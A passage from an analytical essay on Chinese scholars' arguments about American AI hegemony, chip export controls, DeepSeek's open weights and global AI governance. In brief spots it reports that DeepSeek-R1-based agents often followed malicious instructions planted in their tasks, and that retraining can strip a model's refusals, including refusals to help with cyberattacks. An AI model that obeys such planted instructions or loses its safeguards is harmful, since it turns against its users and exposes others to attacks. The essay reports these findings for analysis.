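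Ye and Gao also object to how companies get the example answers and ratings used for tuning. They describe producing these as low-paid, labour-intensive work that often goes to people in developing countries. Online platforms hand out the work in small pieces without an employment contract, so the workers never meet, and the company owns everything they produce. Users also contribute without pay, because their conversations become training data. Ye and Gao add that these conversations may be sold to advertisers, and they follow the media theorist Christian Fuchs in calling what users contribute unpaid "digital labour".

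They quote no workers and give no wage figures. The claim about low pay is plausible but needs those figures. Whether users are exploited is partly a question of theory, since they also get a service, often for free. Both complaints could also apply to a Chinese chatbot.

If national slant enters during tuning, as Bladon and Bent found, then workers in developing countries are handling the material that creates it, a connection Ye and Gao do not make. These workers presumably have little say over the slant, because they follow the company's rules on what a good answer looks like. Publishing those rules might do more to counter one-way acculturation than raising the workers' pay.

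### Computing power and chip controls

Ye and Gao say that a single training run of GPT-4 used more than 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost about 63 million dollars. Both figures are estimates by analysts outside OpenAI, Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong, who published them in an article with the research firm SemiAnalysis in July 2023. The cost is at most 3,150 dollars per chip, well below the purchase price, so it doesn't cover buying the chips. It also leaves out staff and failed attempts, so a newcomer would have had to spend more.

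The account of export controls is the best-supported part of the case. From 2022 the American government stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and the more powerful H100 to China. Nvidia designed two versions that met the rules, the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department then widened its definition of advanced chips, which covered those too, and required extra licences for more than 40 countries to prevent resale to China. Ye and Gao add that poorer countries end up renting computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Google, and so become more dependent on them.

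The American chip controls are official policy, so nobody has to infer the government's purpose from a chatbot's answers. It is less clear that the controls work as Ye and Gao say. Ye and Gao accuse the United States of trying to block latecomers completely, but they also report that DeepSeek trained its model for about 5.5 million dollars. The controls may also work against cultural hegemony, since a country that can't depend on American technology has more reason to build its own models.

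### Gao's forecasts of 2024

Gao had set out his view of American strategy a year earlier, in two solo articles. In the abstract of *论通用人工智能的新突破对世界政治经济的多重影响*, on general AI and the world political economy, Gao (2024) names as landmarks the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, ChatGPT, and OpenAI's video model Sora. He calls general large models an unfinished "singularity innovation". A technological singularity is a point at which growth becomes explosively fast. Large models gave people hope of general AI, with abilities across most fields, but had not yet delivered it. He expected the models to upend search, online shopping and entertainment and to create a kind of production that needs far less human labour.

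The abstract forecasts that the United States will keep this production to itself through a policy of "small yard, high fence". *从独占幻想到全球共享*, Gao's 2024 article in *Studies on Marxism*, explains that this means tightly controlling core technologies inside the "yard" and relaxing the rules for everything outside it. Gao thinks American elites imagine they can do without the rest of the world because AI needs scientists, engineers, machines and capital, rather than the cheap foreign workers that older industries needed. He expects them to admit only close allies with similar values.

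Gao thinks this would backfire. Keeping the technology at home would also shut out foreign customers, and a country that can no longer draw wealth from abroad has less to give its own unemployed. He therefore expects a general crisis of capitalism to break out first in the West. But American companies sell access to their models around the world, so the market isn't as closed as his argument requires. It also seems odd that the United States hoards AI in the 2024 account but floods the world with it in Ye and Gao's 2025 article. The two accounts are consistent if the United States exports its models' answers but keeps the chips and model weights.

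Gao also predicted that large models would break an "asymmetric balance" between China and the United States. The phrase presumably means that America led overall while China had strengths that made up for part of the gap. *超越二元论* (2025), a Chinese article on relations between AI powers, still describes that pattern, with America ahead overall, China ahead in some areas and other countries following. But it draws on rankings from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show what happened later.

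Events up to 2026 support the forecast of technological barriers better than the forecast of a broken balance. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (August 2026), an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, traced U.S. pressure on Chinese technology from the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei to Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy. By then, the second Trump administration had reportedly considered banning Chinese large models altogether. Earlier, as Ye and Gao mention, Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, and two members of Congress proposed the same for U.S. federal devices.

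Gao had predicted barriers to stop American technology from leaving the country, but these measures are meant to keep Chinese technology out. The official reason in Australia and Congress was security, so the measures don't prove that the Chinese models are good. But a general ban would make little sense if hardly anyone in America wanted to use them.

### Deliberate influence by a state

The abstract of Gao's article on the world political economy contains a more serious charge, that the United States may use its lead to manipulate political opinion and overthrow other governments. A slanted answer from a model is not evidence for this, because the slant could come from the training text, from raters following a company's rules or from the model's tendency to agree with the user, without any official's request. Evidence of state influence would be, for example, a government instruction to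 a developer, a contract clause, or a network of false accounts that investigators had traced to a government agency.

Jia and Wang make a similar charge and expect America and its allies to use generative AI for "cognitive warfare", meaning operations to change what a population believes. Their experiment shows how easy such material is to produce. In February 2025 they had DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights any government can download, write ten false news items about the discovery of alien life, with invented data, institutions and interviews.

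## What Gao recommends for China and for global governance

Ye and Gao recommend that other countries become less dependent on GPT by downloading and adapting a family of models that includes DeepSeek-R1, which Jia and Wang used to write their false news. In other articles, Gao argues for national sovereignty over large models, for rules that many parties agree on, and for some limits on openness.

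### The case for DeepSeek

Ye and Gao attribute GPT's success to brute force, meaning more data, more weights and more money. They credit DeepSeek with getting comparable results from better methods. In one of these, the "mixture of experts", DeepSeek splits much of the network into many small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese survey of the state of AI, puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro at about 1.6 trillion weights, of which each token uses about 49 billion, or roughly 3 per cent. The operator still has to store all of them.

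Another method saves memory. To choose the next token, a model uses the earlier ones, and it stores a set of numbers for each so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long conversation these numbers fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek stores a compressed version instead. Its V3 model of December 2024 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer of the network, where standard attention of the same size would need 32,768.

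The third saving comes from comparing answers within a group during reinforcement learning. If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely, without needing an extra network to estimate the expected score.

Ye and Gao put the training cost at about 5.5 million dollars, less than a tenth of GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculates the figure from 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, which comes to 5.576 million dollars. That covers the final training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It is about 9 per cent of the 63 million dollars that outside analysts estimated for a GPT-4 run, a fair comparison because that estimate also leaves out failed attempts. But OpenAI has not published a cost for GPT-4o, so the comparison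 with that model has no firm basis.

Repeating DeepSeek's work from scratch would cost a country far more than 5.5 million dollars, but it can download the finished weights without paying for the training. Ye and Gao's argument therefore depends more on the licence than on the cost.

### Owning, governing and sharing in common

Ye and Gao argue that DeepSeek lets the world own, govern and share AI in common. They use common ownership to mean that developers everywhere can use the technology, and that more efficient methods let them do more with scarce computing power. Common governance means that countries adapt the model to their own needs, run it on their own machines and start to write rules that they previously only received. Common sharing means that firms in poorer countries learn the methods and build products with them.

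The MIT licence supports part of this. A ministry in Nairobi can change DeepSeek's weights and sell what it builds, and DeepSeek can't withdraw the ministry's copy. That freedom is valuable, but it doesn't give the ministry a share in governing the model, because DeepSeek decides what goes into the next version and whether to release it.

Computing power is another difficulty. Ye and Gao object that poor countries become dependent when they rent it from Microsoft and Google, yet they also suggest that technologically strong countries could use open models to offer weaker ones cheap cloud computing. The weaker countries would still be dependent, though they would pay less. In *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, Jiang Tianjiao (2025), a researcher at Fudan's centre, praises a Malaysian project that combines DeepSeek with Huawei's Ascend chips, but only the model is free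 to copy. A Zhejiang University study of the global AI divide, *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究*, also lists talent, data, organisation and rule-making among the things that separate countries, and open weights don't directly supply any of these.

### Mutual acculturation

Ye and Gao expect a cultural benefit they call "mutual acculturation", another term from Qin Yaqing, in which one's own culture and another's merge deeply into a body of knowledge that is both plural and whole. They describe a cycle in which users around the world tune DeepSeek for local purposes, adding local knowledge that then feeds back into the model's global knowledge as training data.

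The first half of the cycle, local adaptation, does happen. A Kenyan university could tune a copy of DeepSeek's model on Kenyan land law, and its teachers would get better lesson plans than GPT gave them. It is much less certain that local knowledge would flow back into DeepSeek's own model. The MIT licence doesn't require the university to share its data or DeepSeek to use them. Model weights are also harder to combine than changes to software, which a maintainer can read line by line before accepting. The more likely result is many local versions, none of which improves the others. This may be good for Kenya, but it is closer to separation than to merging. A test for mutual acculturation would have to check whether later DeepSeek releases handle Kenyan land law better, and whether Kenyan material was the reason.

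A Chinese research report, *Open-Source AI* (2025), is more cautious than Ye and Gao. It warns against taking the benefits of openness for granted and notes wide disagreement over what "open-source AI" means. DeepSeek is a good example of the problem, because it has not published its training data, while Ye and Gao expect people to exchange data along with code and weights.

### Political limits and what retraining can undo

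DeepSeek also has its own political slant. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power, promotes separatism or harms the country's image. The measures don't bind a Brazilian firm that runs DeepSeek in São Paulo, but the firm starts from weights tuned by a company subject to them. That fits the comparison of answers on Taiwan, in which every Chinese model stayed close to Beijing's position. In *Red Open Source*, a master's thesis from Taiwan on DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, Tomek (2025) sees a basic contradiction in Chinese AI between mobilising the masses and centralised censorship.

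This should worry Ye and Gao. If GPT spreads American values because Americans chose its data and ratings, as they argue, then DeepSeek should spread official Chinese ones. They would have to reply that users can change DeepSeek, which is partly true. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Its staff listed about 300 topics that they believed China censored and trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. Bladon and Bent's finding that national slant comes mainly from tuning also suggests that more tuning can remove it.

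But retraining works best on what the trainer thinks to look for. It is easy to notice when a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, but harder to notice when it describes foreign investment slightly more warmly because the investment is Chinese. Facts missing from the original text stay missing unless someone supplies them, and the retraining has to be repeated for each new release. Perplexity also had to decide what a good answer was, so the new model reflects an American company's choices. A government without the staff to do its own retraining would still have to choose between versions made by others.

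This is still more choice than GPT's users have, but the advantage comes from open weights, not from DeepSeek or China. Zhou Li notes that Meta released Muse Glimmer as an open-weights model in August 2026. A country could avoid both OpenAI's terms and Beijing's content rules by starting from an American or French open model, if one were good enough.

### How far Chinese models have spread, and the security worries

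Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* judges that Chinese models, especially open ones, seem to have caught up with or even passed their rivals elsewhere in capability and adoption, though it is uncertain whether the companies can make money from this in the long run. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces the growth of China's open-source community from the "DeepSeek Moment" of January 2025.

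By September 2026 DeepSeek was one of several Chinese developers of open models. Zhou Li reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released that July, came fourth among 189 models in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Like DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, it has downloadable weights. Using these models through their developers' services costs a fraction of what comparable closed American models cost, in some cases less than a tenth. This supports Ye and Gao's forecast that open models would weaken the closed companies' hold on the market, but low prices may explain the spread of these models better than a wish for dialogue between cultures does.

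Ye and Gao claim that running an open model locally also reduces security risks. It does reduce the risk of exposing data, because a hospital that runs the weights on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek, whereas someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends their questions to a company under Chinese law. But the model itself may still be unsafe. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek-R1 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The US government has an interest in the result, and newer models may do better, but local hosting would not fix such a weakness.

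Publishing a model's weights also lets other people use them for harm, and the developer can't take them back. Zhou Li presents it as a success that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5. People can use that skill to repair a hospital's software or to break into it.

### Complex equality and sovereignty

Gao's article on sovereignty begins with Walzer. *How Distributive Justice is Possible* (Gao Jingzhu and Li Kexin, 2024) contrasts Walzer's "complex equality" with simple equality, which applies one standard to everything. Under complex equality, each sphere of life has its own principle. Medical care might go to those who need it and public office to those who are qualified. A rich woman may own a better boat than her neighbours, but she should not also be able to use her money to influence a judge. Walzer calls that kind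 of spillover "dominance" and objects to it more than to her owning a better boat.

Applied to states, this would allow the United States to keep a lead in building models, but not to use that lead to control what Indonesian children learn about Indonesian history or to put pressure on Indonesia's foreign policy. Ye and Gao want developing countries to form a large-model force to protect their national interests, their right to produce knowledge and their cultures.

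Walzer's theory fits Gao's recommendations awkwardly. Walzer thinks a good should be distributed according to what it means to the members of a community, and the world's states probably do not share such meanings about AI. He also regards political power as especially dangerous, because those who hold it can reach into every other sphere. A ministry that controlled the national model could turn political power into control over knowledge, and complex equality forbids this as firmly as it forbids a foreign company from gaining such control. The principle therefore supports both Gao's protection against GPT and limits on the government that provides it.

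In a related argument, Taiwan's Audrey Tang rejects the idea that one sovereign should decide for everyone and wants the 16 indigenous nations there to tune their own small models. That suits Gao's concern for culture better than a single national model would, since a state's official culture can crowd out a minority's much as GPT might. Open weights make tuning a model feasible for minorities too.

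Cost is the other obstacle. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee Gao sat on in 2019, told the newsletter Pekingnology that large models have a high barrier to entry because they need specialised talent and a lot of computing power. Few developing countries could build a leading model alone. A joint one would be cheaper, but the partners would have to agree on whose history it would present. Adapting a Chinese model is easier. In *The Rise of “Sovereign AI” in the Global South* (2026), Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan describe China's offer as open source combined with local deployment. They argue from the cases of Brazil and Indonesia that "sovereign AI", meaning state-led AI governance, helps such countries gain autonomy and a stronger voice.

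Gao has also proposed paying people directly. In *Remedial Responsibility and Global Basic Income in the Era of Large Models* (2024), he draws on the British philosopher David Miller, who separates responsibility for causing an outcome from responsibility for putting it right. Gao assigns the first kind to leading AI companies such as OpenAI and to the American government. He derives a global basic income from Miller's idea of a minimum owed to everyone, and proposes that it start low and rise over time. Even one dollar a day for eight billion people would cost about 2.9 trillion dollars a year, more than ten times what rich countries give in official aid. The United States would have to agree to much of this, but Gao forecasts that it will keep the gains of AI for itself.

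### Consensus governance

In Gao's work, consensus governance means that governments, companies and users set the rules for large models by dealing with one another as equals. Gao's article with Ye explains this kind of consensus most clearly. It borrows the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of "overlapping consensus", in which people with different ideas of justice arrive at similar political judgments. For example, Germany and Vietnam could both sign a rule that hospital records must be kept in the country, even though Germany might want it to protect patients' dignity and Vietnam to protect national security.

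This is a sensible standard, because it doesn't require China and the United States to share a philosophy. But the overlap may be small. Most governments can agree that AI should be safe, but they are less likely to agree on what a model may tell people about Taiwan, and the argument about discourse power is mostly about such questions.

Jiang Xiaojuan (2025) objects in *分布式AI治理* that governments have repeatedly announced consensus on AI at high-level meetings, but have been slow to put it into practice and have achieved little. Jiang blames the attempt to write universal rules from the centre without giving companies and developers enough reason to follow them. She proposes "distributed" governance, which involves many parties, as Gao's proposal does, but requires much less agreement among them. Groups with similar aims would adopt common rules, use technical means to check compliance and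 join into a wider network. Reputation and competition would give firms a reason to take part, while public authorities would still deal with serious harms.

AI is also hard to inspect. A Chinese scholar in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* points out that governments can observe and control the things involved in trade and climate change, whereas algorithms and models move freely through cyberspace and offer no clear "governance anchor point". Open models are even harder to inspect because nobody knows where all the copies are.

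### Holistic alignment and the limits of openness

Gao considered the dangers of open models before DeepSeek became famous. In *Holistic Alignment Based Technological Diffusion*, Gao and Zhang (2024) attribute the open release of models to commercial advantage and developers' ideals of equality and democracy. They name three challenges: earning money from open models, the acceleration of social change, and threats to security. They recommend addressing the last two by keeping some models closed to slow the technology's spread, and by aligning models with society's rules.

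They call the alignment they want "holistic". It has three parts:

- **Graded alignment** proceeds in steps, which presumably means stricter demands on models that can do more harm.
- **Dual alignment** adapts people to models as well as models to people.
- **Whole-process alignment** covers every stage of a model's production, and so would include the choice of data as well as the final tuning.

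Transparency and negotiation are the means of achieving all three. Open weights help with transparency, but they create a problem for whole-process alignment because other people can keep changing a model after its release. Perplexity can retrain a model to remove its refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, and somebody else can use the same kind of retraining to remove a refusal to help with a cyberattack. Keeping a model closed avoids this but leaves its developer in control.

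Dual alignment is the oddest of the three, given Gao's fear that GPT shapes people from within. In *人与大模型的共在与双重对齐* (2024), he argues that people should form a shared outlook with large models, in Gadamer's sense, without becoming dependent on them. The line between adapting and depending is hard to draw, but one practical test is whether people can still do the work without the model. In *基于大模型的知识生产与启蒙辩证法* (2024), he proposes "handcrafted oases" where people go on producing knowledge from bodily experience and use absurdity, metaphor and rhetoric against machine rationality. A university could easily start one with a fieldwork course that bans chatbots. Metaphors offer poor protection, since models produce them easily, but the oases would give people useful practice in working without models.

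At the end of their article, Ye and Gao return to the limits of openness, warning that the democratisation of technology may bring disorder and that open and closed models need a balance. They don't say what that balance should be. A developer could, for example, offer a powerful model as a closed service for six months, fix the problems that emerge and then publish the weights. Someone would have to decide which models must wait, and poorer countries would again have to rent access during the wait.

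### Chinese policy in 2025 and 2026

Many of Gao's recommendations are aims, such as common governance, mutual acculturation and equal dialogue, with no budget, timetable or responsible body. Fewer are measures that China could carry out: continuing to release open models, providing cheap computing power abroad, helping other countries run models locally, and withholding some weights when release looks dangerous.

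Official policy matches the first three fairly well. Jiang Tianjiao recounts that China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed an international initiative on open-source cooperation. In August the State Council called AI an international public good. Ye and Gao use the same phrase for DeepSeek, but they are quoting a speech Xi Jinping gave that April, so the shared wording doesn't show that officials were following Gao.

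In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years (Powell, 2026, *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*). Spread across some 130 countries, that is about eight people per country each year. This would help a ministry that needs a few engineers to run an open model, but it won't produce a national AI industry.

China has also gone further than Gao recommended in building institutions. *人工智能的四个“时代之问”，中国如何作答* (2026), by a law scholar at Tongji University, reports the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which is meant to give developing countries an equal part in making rules. Talks between the two leading powers, China and the United States, are at an earlier stage. Their heads of state agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS, a security research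 centre at Tsinghua University.

China's domestic policy is less like Gao's consensus among equals. The Tongji scholar explains that "governance" in China means cooperation among many parties under the government's leadership. Models that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and go on an official register before launch. This resembles graded and whole-process alignment, since the state checks some models more strictly and starts before release. But a company launching a chatbot in China can't negotiate an exemption from core socialist values, and any weights it later releases globally will already have been through that process.
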